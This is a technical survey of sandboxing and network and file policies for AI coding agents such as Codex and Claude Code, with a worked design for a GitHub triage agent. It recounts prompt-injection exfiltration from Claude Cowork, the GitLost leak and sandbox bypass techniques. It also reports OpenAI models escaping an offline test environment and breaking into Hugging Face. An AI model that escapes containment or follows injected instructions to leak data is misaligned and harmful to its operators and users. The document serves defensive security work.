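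Codex runs commands in the user's existing environment and limits them there. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) explains that many developers have built up a personal set of tools on their laptops. Reproducing that set in a container takes work, and some tasks depend on programs that run only on the host.

OpenAI considered two ready-made sandboxes for Codex on Windows. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the company rejected AppContainer, Windows' built-in application sandbox, because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent may call any tool a developer has. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, offered stronger isolation, but it would have put Codex in an empty desktop, away from the user's project and tools, and home editions of Windows do not include it.

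Prasakis found some support for OpenAI's concern about convenience. In an informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Sandbox users reported difficulties that included sharing files and setting up the environment. The sample came largely from Prasakis's contacts and university, so the percentages may not apply more widely.

Willison takes the opposite approach with what he calls external sandboxes. The agent runs on the user's Mac as usual, but its commands go to a separate Linux system, which can be on the same computer and can access only the folders the user shares. His three prototypes use the WebAssembly emulator, Apple's container software, and QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. All three accept commands in the same format, so a user can switch between Claude Code, Codex and the smaller agent Pi without changing the sandbox.

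Willison considered running the agent inside the sandbox but decided to keep it outside. This prevents the agent's commands from modifying the agent itself and makes the boundary easier to define and audit. The boundary holds only if every command runs inside the sandbox, so his instructions for Pi turn off its built-in tools, which would otherwise act directly on the Mac.

An external sandbox hides more of the computer than Codex does by default, since Codex lets commands read most of the user's files. But commands in the external sandbox run on Linux even when the user has a Mac, so they cannot build a Mac application or use other software that needs macOS.

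Both approaches usually let the agent change the project itself. OpenAI warns that an agent could insert malicious code into a package in the project folder, and that the user's editor might later run it outside the sandbox. A virtual machine with write access to the same folder has the same weakness.

### Custom code around standard components

For claude.ai, Anthropic focused its security review on the parts its engineers had built around gVisor and seccomp. The failures described earlier supported this choice, because Anthropic had built both the network proxy that failed and the flawed start-up code in Claude Code.

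This evidence comes from one company's account of its own products, and standard components have flaws too. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed four flaws that developers have since patched, one in a widely used container runtime and three in coding products. Four cases are too few to show which kind of code fails more often. But operators can usually install a public fix for a flaw in a standard component, whereas a company has to find and repair the flaws in its own code.

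Custom code is also more exposed than its size suggests, because it often handles the points where something must cross the boundary, such as shared folders, network requests and project settings. An attacker who can't break the hypervisor will look for mistakes in that code.

Codex on Windows shows how such code accumulates. Wiesen's first version restricted file writes with standard Windows permissions. It tried to block network access by setting environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address, but programs that ignored those variables could still connect. OpenAI replaced the variables with Windows Firewall rules, which have to apply to a particular user account. Codex therefore creates special accounts to run its commands. The set-up requires administrator rights and a separate program, and another program launches the commands. OpenAI has to maintain all this configuration code,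 although Windows now enforces the limits.

A company can reduce this risk by using a standard component with as few additions as possible. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker partly for this reason. Firecracker's virtual machines start with no connection to the host except the channels the operator opens, so there are fewer channels to check.

### Which mechanism to choose

The right mechanism depends mainly on who supplies the code, whose machine it could damage, and whether separate customers, or tenants, share the hardware.

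| Who supplies the code | Machine at risk | Do tenants share hardware? | Suitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer and an agent, using familiar packages | The developer's laptop | No | Operating-system rules on each command |
| An agent whose user cannot judge its commands | The user's computer | No | A virtual machine that sees only chosen folders |
| Strangers, through an unfamiliar project | The developer's laptop | No | A microVM or full virtual machine |
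| A company's own staff | A server with no other purpose | No | A container, or gVisor for more protection |
| Strangers | A company's server | No | A new microVM for each task |
| Many customers | A provider's servers | Yes | A microVM for each customer, or gVisor with further barriers around it |
| Authors of small programs in a supported language | Any | Either | WebAssembly, inside a virtual machine if tenants share hardware |

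Practice varies most when tenants share hardware. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* calls hardware virtualisation the usual standard for multi-tenant clouds, but Anthropic uses gVisor for claude.ai and reports that it has held. Direct comparisons could help settle the matter, but Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and access-control systems against each other on a shared benchmark. The case for microVMs rests mostly on how little of the host the code inside them can reach, not on measured escape rates.

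The triage agent belongs in the row for strangers' code on a company's server, because an issue can include a script that supposedly reproduces a bug. The agent already runs in a virtual machine, which protects the systems outside it. But the harness and both credentials are inside the same machine, so it doesn't protect the credentials from the script.

The company should therefore keep the harness and the tools that use GitHub where they are, and send only shell commands to a new microVM for each issue. It can start each microVM from a snapshot that contains the test suite's packages and no credentials, then discard it when the agent finishes. If its hosting service does not support nested virtualisation, it can rent microVMs from a sandbox provider or use gVisor, which exposes more of the host kernel.

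A hostile script can then no longer read the GitHub token from its environment or rewrite the harness, and nothing it leaves behind can affect the next issue. It can still read any file the company copies into the microVM and connect to any network address the company permits. The comment tool remains outside the microVM and can still publish private code.

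## Setting what the agent can read and write

A file policy lists which files an agent's commands can read and which they can change. By default, most coding agents let commands write inside the workspace, the folder that holds the project, and read most of the rest of the machine. A few files in the workspace stay read-only because they configure the agent or run automatically.

### The usual policy

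Codex's built-in `:workspace` profile is a typical example. In a Git project, it lets commands edit the source files without the user approving each change. Commands cannot change `.git`, which holds the project's history and settings, or `.codex`, which holds Codex's own settings. They can read any file that the user's account can read, and they have no network access.

OpenAI protects the two folders because other programs act on what is in them. For example, Git automatically runs scripts in `.git/hooks` at certain moments, such as before a commit. If an agent could put a script there, the user's next commit would run it outside the sandbox. A command that could edit `.codex/config.toml` could change the settings Codex uses the next time it starts.

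A read-only `.git` folder also stops sandboxed commands from committing, since a commit writes to that folder. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, when the agent works in a linked worktree (a second working folder attached to the same repository), Claude Code lets sandboxed commands write to the shared `.git` folder, except for its hooks and configuration. The agent can then commit but can't plant a hook, though a faulty command could still damage the project's history.

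The table compares the two products' policies with the advice of NVIDIA's security team.

| | Codex `:workspace` profile | Claude Code sandbox, when on | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands can write | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace, and some other places with the user's approval |
| Protected files | `.git` and `.codex` | Claude Code's settings files and other listed paths | All agent configuration, even if the user would approve a change |
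| What commands can read outside the workspace | Anything the user's account can read | Most of the machine, including SSH keys and cloud credentials | Nothing, except listed files |

NVIDIA treats the limits on writes as mandatory because many files outside the workspace affect other programs. A terminal runs the commands in `~/.zshrc` whenever it starts. A changed address in `~/.gitconfig` can send private data to an attacker's server, and a fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin` can run in place of the real one. NVIDIA therefore advises companies to block writes to such files even when a user approves the write.

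### Reads outside the workspace

NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but does not make this mandatory. OpenAI permits these reads because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and configuration stored elsewhere on the machine, and many ordinary tasks would fail without access to those files. It accepts that commands may also be able to read sensitive files, such as configuration files containing API keys.

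Turning off the network reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A sandboxed command can't upload a key it has read, but it can print the key, and the harness then adds the output to the model's context. The model can then include the key in a call to a tool that runs outside the sandbox, and that tool can send it over the network.

A policy can also let an agent use its tools while blocking its access to secrets. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives the example `workspace-only`, which blocks the whole file system and then reopens the workspace and a minimal set of folders that common tools need. This works because a rule for a narrower path overrides a rule for a broader one. If two rules name the same path, the one that denies access takes precedence. The drawback is that a compiler installed in an unusual place stops working until someone adds its folder to the policy.

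Claude Code has a setting that blocks commands from reading home directories and mounted drives but leaves the working folders readable. This protects most personal files and credentials, and tools installed in system folders keep working. Developers who install programming-language tools in their home directory have to add exceptions.

Blocking only known secrets breaks less, but it depends on a complete list. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so it protects only those that a user or administrator names. Patterns can help when file locations vary. For example, a Codex rule can deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, a common place for passwords and keys. On Linux and Windows, however, Codex may have to find the matching files before the sandbox starts, and it may search only to a set depth, so a key stored deeper in the project could remain readable.

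A company that sets these rules for its staff also has to stop developers from adding their own exceptions. Claude Code combines the lists of readable paths from all its settings files, so a developer can reopen a folder that the company has blocked. Administrators can prevent this by configuring Claude Code to accept only the company's list of exceptions.

Claude Cowork and Willison's external sandboxes instead give the agent's commands access only to the folders that the user shares. Cowork lets the user share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. The last option would prevent some of the deletions that Zhong and colleagues found in public reports, although an agent that can write to a file can still replace everything in it.

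An agent limited to a few shared folders can still reach files outside them if the software checks paths incorrectly. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside a shared folder can lead outside it. Anthropic warns that software must follow the link to its destination before checking whether access is allowed.

### Permitted writes that run later

A sandbox limits a command while it runs, but any files the command changes stay changed afterwards. If a program outside the sandbox later runs one of those files, the sandbox's limits no longer apply.

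OpenAI's warning about altered packages uses the example of Prettier, a program that formats code. Many projects keep a copy in `node_modules`, a folder inside the workspace for installed packages. If an agent added malicious code to that copy and the user's editor ran Prettier on every save, the next save would run that code with the user's full access. The user may not notice the change beforehand, because projects usually tell Git to ignore `node_modules`, so the change does not appear in Git's list of changed files.

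Sometimes the agent can trigger the later run itself. Claude Code lets users list commands that don't work inside the sandbox so that they run outside it. Anthropic warns about commands that act on a file in the workspace, such as `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a project file. The agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run the command outside it. Anthropic therefore recommends giving a tool access to one more folder or host, if that is enough, instead of running it outside the sandbox.

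Network limits also depend on file limits. Claude Code's file restrictions can be switched off while its network restrictions stay on, but Anthropic says a command could then change a startup file or Claude Code's own settings and gain wider access on the next run.

Protecting more files can't solve this completely, because a coding agent's job is to write code that someone will run. OpenAI also lists build steps, package-manager scripts and shared folders as places where a write may take effect later. It relies on the model's training to reduce the remaining risk.

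A developer can stop the agent from altering installed packages by making them read-only, but then the agent can't add or update any. Alternatively, the developer can delete `node_modules` after the agent finishes and reinstall it from a trusted source. A third option is to run the editor's formatting and build tools inside the sandbox, so that any code the agent altered runs under the same limits as the agent.

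### Configuration that loads before the user trusts a folder

Write restrictions stop an agent from changing its own settings, but a stranger's project can already contain harmful settings, as in the Claude Code start-up flaws described earlier. In the most direct case, the project's settings file defined a hook, a command that the harness runs when a certain event occurs.

The security company Check Point found two flaws of this kind, according to biuroprasowe.pl's *Alarm dla deweloperów*. One, CVE-2025-59536, bypassed the user's consent to MCP servers. The other, CVE-2026-21852, let a project redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, which exposed the user's API key. That key could give access to files the user's team had stored in the cloud. A file policy for shell commands would not have prevented the theft, because the harness itself sent the key.

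Anthropic made Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before loading a project's settings, using external tools or sending API traffic. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's machine.

The trust prompt still covers a whole folder with one question, and a user may accept it without reading the settings. Claude Code therefore limits what a trusted project's settings can change. For example, they cannot turn off the file restrictions. If an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code also ignores project settings that would loosen it.

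GitLab protects configuration on its servers through code review. It reads an agent's configuration only from the project's default branch, the main version of the code, so a proposed change has no effect until someone merges it. The review has to be careful because the configuration can include a set-up script that runs before the sandbox starts and can read the access tokens of the user who started the agent. GitLab recommends requiring a security reviewer's approval for any change to the configuration file.

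### What runs outside the sandbox

A file policy applies only to programs inside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Anthropic's current documentation lists several things that run outside it:

- The built-in tools for reading and editing files and for using the web follow Claude Code's permission rules instead.
- Hooks, local MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor) run with the user's full access. So do small helpers, such as the command that fills in the status line.
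- Mods, which are extensions that run their own code inside Claude Code, can open files, use the network and start programs without sandbox limits.
- Most commands that the user types directly run outside, as do commands on the exclusion list and failed commands that Claude gets permission to retry without the sandbox.

If a user blocks a file with the sandbox's `denyRead` setting, shell commands can't read it, but Claude's Read tool still can. A `Read` deny rule in the permission settings is better because it stops both the Read tool and sandboxed commands from reading the file. Anthropic explains that Claude Code enforces permission rules itself, so they hold even if the model tries to ignore them. But they don't restrict hooks or local MCP servers, which could still open the file.

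Codex's permission profiles have similar gaps. They do not cover MCP servers, connections to other apps, or tools that control a browser, all of which have separate controls.

NVIDIA recommends closing these gaps by sandboxing the whole code editor and everything it starts, including hooks and MCP servers. Anthropic's open-source sandbox software can also wrap the entire Claude Code process. Some tools will then fail unless the user makes exceptions, because they need programs on the host, such as a local database. Anyone who keeps the narrower sandbox should check each hook and MCP server as carefully as any other program they install.

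### A file policy for the triage agent

The triage agent needs much less access than a developer's assistant. The snapshot for its microVMs can include every compiler and package that the test suite uses, so the main argument for broad read access does not apply. The company can block access to everything else.

In the policy below, `/work` holds a copy of the public repository and `/opt/packages` holds the packages the tests need. The `.github` folder contains the company's automated build scripts, and `AGENTS.md` contains standing instructions for coding agents.

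| Rule | What it prevents | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| `copy in: public repository only` | A script from an issue reading private source code | It can't run tests that need private code |
| `write: /work, /tmp` | Changes to the compilers and packages that later commands use | Tests that write elsewhere fail until someone changes them |
| `read only: /usr, /opt/packages` | Altered copies of installed tools | It can't upgrade an installed package to test a fix |
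| `read only: /work/.git` | Planted Git hooks and changed Git settings | It can't commit, so the pull-request tool must do it |
| `read only: /work/.github, /work/AGENTS.md` | Changes to build scripts and to the agent's instructions | It can't repair a broken build script |
| `deny: everything else` | Access to files that nobody thought to list | A missing tool stops the work until someone adds it |
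| `load configuration: default branch only` | An outsider's proposed settings taking effect | Staff can't try new settings in a pull request |
| `copy out: changed source files, no links` | Altered packages leaving the microVM | It can't propose changes that include links |
| `at end: delete microVM` | Hidden changes affecting the next issue | Each run has to rebuild the project |

A hostile script that gains full control of the microVM could override the read-only rules inside it, so the harness should check the protected paths again when it copies files out and reject any change to them. The harness must also refuse symbolic links, because a link planted in `/work` could make it copy a file from the harness's own machine into a public pull request. The script could not change what the harness copies in, which configuration the harness loads, or whether the microVM is deleted, because the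 company controls those from outside the microVM.

The policy does not cover the agent's file-reading tool, which runs outside the microVM and can still open every private repository. To stop the model from reading private code, the company has to restrict that tool separately.

The policy also doesn't make the proposed code safe to run. If the company's build service automatically tests every pull request, it will run the agent's changes before a maintainer has read them. The company should either make those tests wait for a maintainer's approval or run them in another sandbox that contains no credentials.

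## Limiting network access and keeping credentials out

The file policy keeps private source code out of the triage agent's microVM, but it doesn't stop a hostile script running there from using the network. The script could send out whatever it can read, download more hostile code or probe the company's internal servers.

File limits and network limits depend on each other, so an exception to one can undo the other. A command that can change a startup file may gain network access on the next run. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys.

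### The path of a network request

A sandbox should start with no network access, so a test inside it that tries to download a file from `data.example.com` would fail. Codex keeps the network off until the user turns it on. Claude Code's egress allowlist, the list of network destinations the sandbox permits, starts empty.

To allow some connections, the operator runs a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests from the code inside. The operating system has to block every other connection out of the sandbox, because the code can ignore its proxy settings. In Codex, network access and the proxy are separate settings. OpenAI warns that if a user turns on the network without the proxy, commands can connect directly to any destination.

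The proxy compares the requested hostname with the allowlist. In Codex, the rule `*.example.com` covers `data.example.com` but not `example.com`, while `**.example.com` covers both. A rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it.

A permitted domain name can still lead to the wrong machine, because its owner decides which IP address it points to. Codex therefore looks up the address and refuses the connection if the lookup fails or the address is local or private, like that of an internal company server. An attacker who controls the name could change the address between this check and the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. If hostile DNS is a concern, it recommends additional limits at a lower layer of the network.

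If no rule covers the destination, the proxy can refuse the request or ask someone. Claude Code asks the user, unless an administrator has fixed the list of allowed destinations. For its own staff, OpenAI allows the destinations it expects, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Nobody is watching the triage agent, so its proxy should refuse the request.

The proxy should also log each decision. For every blocked request, NVIDIA's OpenShell shows the host, the port, the program that made the request and, when available, the path and HTTP method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something. These records can reveal an agent looking for a way around a limit. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) recommends watching for repeated failures followed by a different approach.

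A clear refusal can also help an agent that is doing legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes an open-source sandbox from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that names the rule when it refuses a request. In one example, an agent is allowed to post to the chat service Slack three times in ten minutes. The error on the fourth attempt states that limit, so the agent can wait before trying again.

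Operators should check which destinations a product allows automatically. GitLab's sandbox always permits connections to the machine itself (`localhost`), the machine that hosts the container, the customer's GitLab server and the service that runs GitLab's agents. Even with an empty allowlist, the agent's commands can still reach the GitLab server.

Many tasks need the network only at the start, to download packages. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex has a set-up phase with network access, after which the agent works offline by default. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy whose rules can change during a run, so a sandbox can download its packages and then lose access to the sites they came from. Both approaches work only if the set-up code is trustworthy, since a malicious package could use the network during set-up.

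These rules don't cover tools that run outside the sandbox. Codex, for instance, can search the web even when its commands have no network access. By default it searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to get new text to the model. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

### What a proxy can see

Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts the data exchanged between a program and the server it contacts. A proxy that doesn't decrypt this traffic can identify the host the program requests, but not what the program does there. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way.

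The proxy also relies on the hostname the program gives it. That hostname can differ from the one inside the encrypted request, and some large hosting services route the request by the inner one. Anthropic warns that sandboxed code could use this technique, called domain fronting, to reach hosts outside the allowlist, and suggests using a custom proxy that decrypts the traffic.

21st.dev's *Security & limits* explains how such a proxy works. The operator installs an extra root certificate in the sandbox, which makes programs there accept the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy decrypts the request, inspects or changes it, and sends it to the real server over a new encrypted connection.

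| | Proxy that doesn't decrypt | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The hostname that the program supplied | Also the hostname inside the request |
| Action | Hidden | The method and path |
| Credentials | Hidden | Visible, so the proxy can refuse or replace them |
| Contents | Hidden | Visible, unless the program encrypted them separately |

Decrypting traffic allows much finer rules. One of Cloudflare's examples permits only GET requests, and logs and refuses everything else. That would stop an ordinary file upload, but not every leak, since a GET request can carry data in its URL.

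Decryption also has drawbacks. The proxy can read every password and document that passes through it, so a flaw in the proxy does more damage. Some programs also don't accept the added certificate. Anthropic lists several command-line tools, including GitHub's, that may fail on macOS, and offers a setting called `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` for using them with a decrypting proxy. A company can limit these problems by decrypting traffic only to hosts where it matters what action is taken or which account is used.

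### How files left Claude Cowork through a permitted address

An allowlist can work exactly as configured and still let files out, as happened with Claude Cowork. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine that can reach only permitted hosts. One of these was Anthropic's service, `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork cannot work without it.

Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside report. A malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file-storage service, the Files API. The proxy let the request through because its destination was on the allowlist. The API key determines which account receives an upload, so the files went to the attacker's Anthropic account.

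The proxy checked only where the request was going, and the attacker and the user were customers of the same service. The files therefore went to an address that was not suspicious, and nothing broke out of the virtual machine.

Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that permits the use of every function the host offers. The entry for `api.anthropic.com` was there to let Cowork query the model, but it also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

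The same reasoning applies to other common entries. A package registry lets people publish packages as well as download them, and a code host lets anyone with an account create a repository and upload files to it. Anthropic's documentation gives `github.com` as an example of a domain broad enough that allowing it can leak data. Local connections can grant even more access. Docker, the container software, accepts commands through a local socket, and a sandboxed program that can use this socket effectively has access to the whole host.

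Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that intercepts and decrypts traffic to its API. Each virtual machine receives its own session token. The proxy passes only requests that carry that token, so a request with an attacker's key never leaves the virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because a request's origin can be identified only there. On Anthropic's servers, a Cowork request looks the same as any other customer's. But code with full control of the virtual machine could tamper with the proxy and the other limits enforced there.

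According to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway so agents never receive API keys?* (2026), OpenShell removes any credential that sandboxed code supplies with a model request and adds the operator's own. Anthropic's proxy rejects a request with a foreign key, whereas OpenShell sends it under the operator's account, but neither sends anything to the attacker's account.

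Both repairs cover traffic to the model provider. A company that allows traffic to any other service where outsiders can open accounts needs an equivalent rule for that service.

### Reach through allowed services

Sandboxed code may be able to use the network connections of a service it is allowed to contact. Some services fetch web pages on request, for example to preview a link. Code that can contact such a service can obtain pages from hosts it cannot contact directly. The headers that Anthropic blocked in Cowork would have allowed something similar.

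Flaws in an allowed service can extend this reach further. GitLab warns that an agent that takes over a service on the allowlist gains that service's network access. If the service can reach the open internet or the company's internal network, so can the agent. Code in the sandbox may therefore reach more than the allowlist shows, so operators need to know what each listed service can contact.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an evaluation environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test environment* (2026).

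OpenAI then cut many of the connections from its training and testing environments, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It also had AI agents search these environments for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every remaining service, each of which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network limits and told the vendors.

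In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was also meant to be offline. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, then resumed it without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rebuilt systems, in which sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get out. OpenAI also concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models, and it now monitors them in most settings.

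The July models were running without their usual safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would try to break out. The search for flaws is more relevant to other companies, because logging and authentication services are common and their operators often assume that only trusted programs will contact them. InfoQ recommends that sensitive services check the identity and permissions of every caller, even when a request comes from a trusted development environment. Operators can also restrict what each allowed service may contact and remove any service the agent doesn't need.

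### Placeholder credentials

Sandboxed code often has credentials that it doesn't need. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit the environment variables of the program that started them, including any keys stored there. Users can turn on a setting that removes Anthropic and cloud-provider credentials. OpenAI's hosted Codex makes secrets available during setup and deletes them before the agent starts work.

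Some code needs to log in to a service, for example to install a private package. Credential substitution lets it do so without holding the credential. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential after a request leaves the sandbox.

In the setup that Docker's *Manage credentials* describes, the operator stores the secret on the host and specifies which service it belongs to. Code in the sandbox gets only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. When the code sends a request, the proxy on the host checks whether the destination matches the service. If it does, the proxy writes the real value into the appropriate header and forwards the request. Amazon's cloud services require a cryptographic signature on each request, so Strands Box's gateway signs those requests itself.

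A hostile script that prints every environment variable gets only placeholders, which are useless anywhere else. The model also cannot reveal a key that never enters its context. A service could still expose the secret by repeating it in a reply, so the proxy in Varlock, a tool for managing secrets, removes the real value from responses before they reach the sandbox.

Substitution has gaps that depend on the configuration:

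- Docker's proxy adds credentials only to HTTPS requests. It forwards unencrypted requests that the network policy allows without removing credentials that the code supplied, so an attacker's key could pass through.
- Docker also has an option for services that use OAuth, a common login system, that sends the real token into the sandbox.
- E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, notes that its rules for adding credentials don't limit which hosts the code can contact. The operator has to set those limits separately, and should add credentials only for trusted hosts, because those hosts receive the real secret.

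Substitution keeps code in the sandbox from stealing a key but not from misusing it. The proxy adds the key to any matching request from the sandbox, whether it comes from the test suite or a hostile script. If the key permits deleting a repository, the script can delete the repository without ever seeing the key. But the script can do this only while the sandbox is running, whereas a stolen key would work from anywhere until someone revoked it.

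To limit misuse, the operator has to restrict what the credential or the proxy permits. Cloudflare's proxy can use a different credential for each sandbox and apply its own rules when a service offers only broad permissions. For example, a proxy that allows only GET requests to a code host would block the script's attempt to delete the repository, even if the key permits deletion.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a credential remains useful. In one arrangement Cloudflare describes, the sandbox holds a token that only proves its identity. The sandbox exchanges this token for an access token that expires very soon, and the operator can cancel the identity token when the task ends. Many services don't support this exchange, so a company may have to build it. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a session token with narrower permissions.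 Anthropic can revoke this token without logging the user out.

All these designs make the proxy more important to security. It may hold every secret the agent uses, and it has to interpret traffic from hostile code correctly. In AWS's account of the Strands Box design, Brooker acknowledges that the system's interpreters and traffic interceptors add to the trusted computing base and that a bug in them could let an agent bypass the rules. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively.

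### A network policy for the triage agent

The triage agent's microVM needs different network rules from the harness and GitHub tools, which run outside it. Commands in the microVM can run offline because the snapshot includes the test suite's packages, but the harness has to reach GitHub and the model provider.

The company should therefore start the microVM without a network device. Then even a script that gains full control of the microVM cannot open a network connection. For the harness, the company can run a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway decrypts traffic to GitHub and the model provider and holds the GitHub token and the provider's key, while the harness keeps only placeholders for them.

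| Rule | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| `microVM: no network` | A script sending out data, downloading more code or probing internal servers | The script's output still goes back to the model |
| `harness: gateway only` | The harness or its tools connecting directly to other hosts | Any flaw in the gateway affects everything behind it |
| `gateway: GitHub API and model API only` | Connections to an attacker's server | GitHub and the model provider have connections of their own |
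| `credentials: replace with the company's own` | Uploads to an attacker's account at either service | Harmful requests under the company's own account |
| `GitHub: read files and issues, comment, open pull requests` | Deleting repositories, creating new ones or changing settings | Comments and pull requests can contain any text |
| `model API: model queries only` | Use of the provider's file storage | The provider receives everything in the agent's context |
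| `GitHub token: new for each issue, revoked at the end` | Use of a stolen token after the run | Misuse during the run |
| `log all requests, alert on refusals` | Repeated attempts going unnoticed | A harmful request that the rules permit looks normal |

The policy makes the agent somewhat less capable. A test that needs a live website will fail, and staff will have to add new packages to the snapshot before the agent can use them.

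An agent can still leak private code through GitHub, as happened in the GitLost case. If it reads a private file and posts the contents as a public comment, the gateway allows the request because both the request and the host are permitted and the token is the company's own. A pull request on the public repository can expose the same code in its description, branch name or proposed changes.

The company could prevent this leak by limiting the token to the public repository, but the agent then couldn't trace bugs into the private ones. If the agent keeps access to the private repositories, the network policy can't stop it from revealing their code in a comment, because the comment tool needs the same connection for ordinary replies.

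## What a sandbox cannot judge when the model chooses the request

A sandbox does not check the facts that make it wrong for the triage agent to post private code in a public comment.

### What the checks examine

A sandbox allows or blocks each request based on the process making it, the resource involved and the operation requested. For example, it may let the test suite write to `/work` but not to `/usr`. But whether an action is right can also depend on who wanted it, what data influenced it and what effects it will have.

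The sandbox's decision is a function $D(p, r, o)$ of the process $p$, the resource $r$ and the operation $o$, so two requests with the same $p$, $r$ and $o$ always get the same decision. If one is legitimate and the other isn't, the decision is wrong for one of them, however carefully the company wrote its rules.

Suppose the triage agent posts the comment "The billing service retries a failed payment five times." In one case, a maintainer asked the agent to tell a customer this. In another, a stranger's issue led the model to look up the number in a private repository. Both comments go through the same tool to the same address with the same token. A gateway that decrypts traffic can read the comment, but it can't distinguish the two cases because the text is identical.

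The same thing happens when the agent leaks a whole file, as in the GitLost case. The table shows what happens to the file as it passes through the company's controls.

| Step | What the control checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The file tool opens the private file | Whether the GitHub token can read that repository | Allowed |
| The harness sends the file's text to the model | Whether the request is a model query under the company's own key | Allowed |
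| The model requests a comment that quotes the file | Whether the request names a real tool and has valid arguments | Allowed |
| The comment tool contacts GitHub | Whether the gateway permits the host, the operation and the credential | Allowed |
| GitHub publishes the comment | Whether the token can comment on that issue | Allowed |

The microVM is not involved, because the agent ran no shell command. Every control works as designed, but none connects the first step with the last. Once the file's text is in the model's context, nothing marks it as private, so the comment tool receives an ordinary string.

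A sandbox checks the same facts about an ordinary program, but a programmer has decided in advance which requests that program makes. Reviewers can read a backup program's code and confirm that it sends files only to the backup server. An agent's model chooses its requests during the run, partly based on text that strangers wrote. The company also has to give the agent enough access for every task it might get. The triage agent may need every private repository at some point in a year to work on bugs, so it can read all of them even while working on a bug that involves none.

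### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a service program that someone else owns. Even if the system prevents all unauthorised access, the service can still harm the customer by doing its job badly or passing the data to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but noted that the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. A leak usually leaves no sign. Anthropic describes the same difficulty with agents, where the log shows only a successful, authorised call after injected text has led an agent to send data out.

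Lampson listed several ways for the data to get out. The service could write the data to a file that the service's owner can read, or vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program measures. It could also encode data in a legitimate channel, such as the bill that the owner must receive. Restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would be much harder.

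The triage agent's comments are also a legitimate channel, and they can carry far more information than a bill because they are free text. The company could restrict them to 16 standard replies. Each choice of reply would then carry at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, and leaking a 128-bit key this way would take at least 32 replies. Leaking source code would become impractical, but the agent could no longer explain a bug in its own words.

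One of Lampson's rules, total isolation, would prevent leaks by forbidding the confined program from calling any other program. He considered it impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. Another rule, masking, lets the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Masking can work for a bill, because the customer can calculate the correct amount from the owner's published terms. To mask an agent's reply to a bug report, the company would have to know the right answer beforehand, and then it wouldn't need the agent.

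Lampson's service leaks data to its own owner, but the triage agent can leak data even if its model and harness come from honest suppliers, because a stranger can put the instructions in an issue.

### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", which David C applied to language models, comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write in its own directory to record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler did.

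Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's. When the compiler opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and not all of these concerned files.

Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not supply one.

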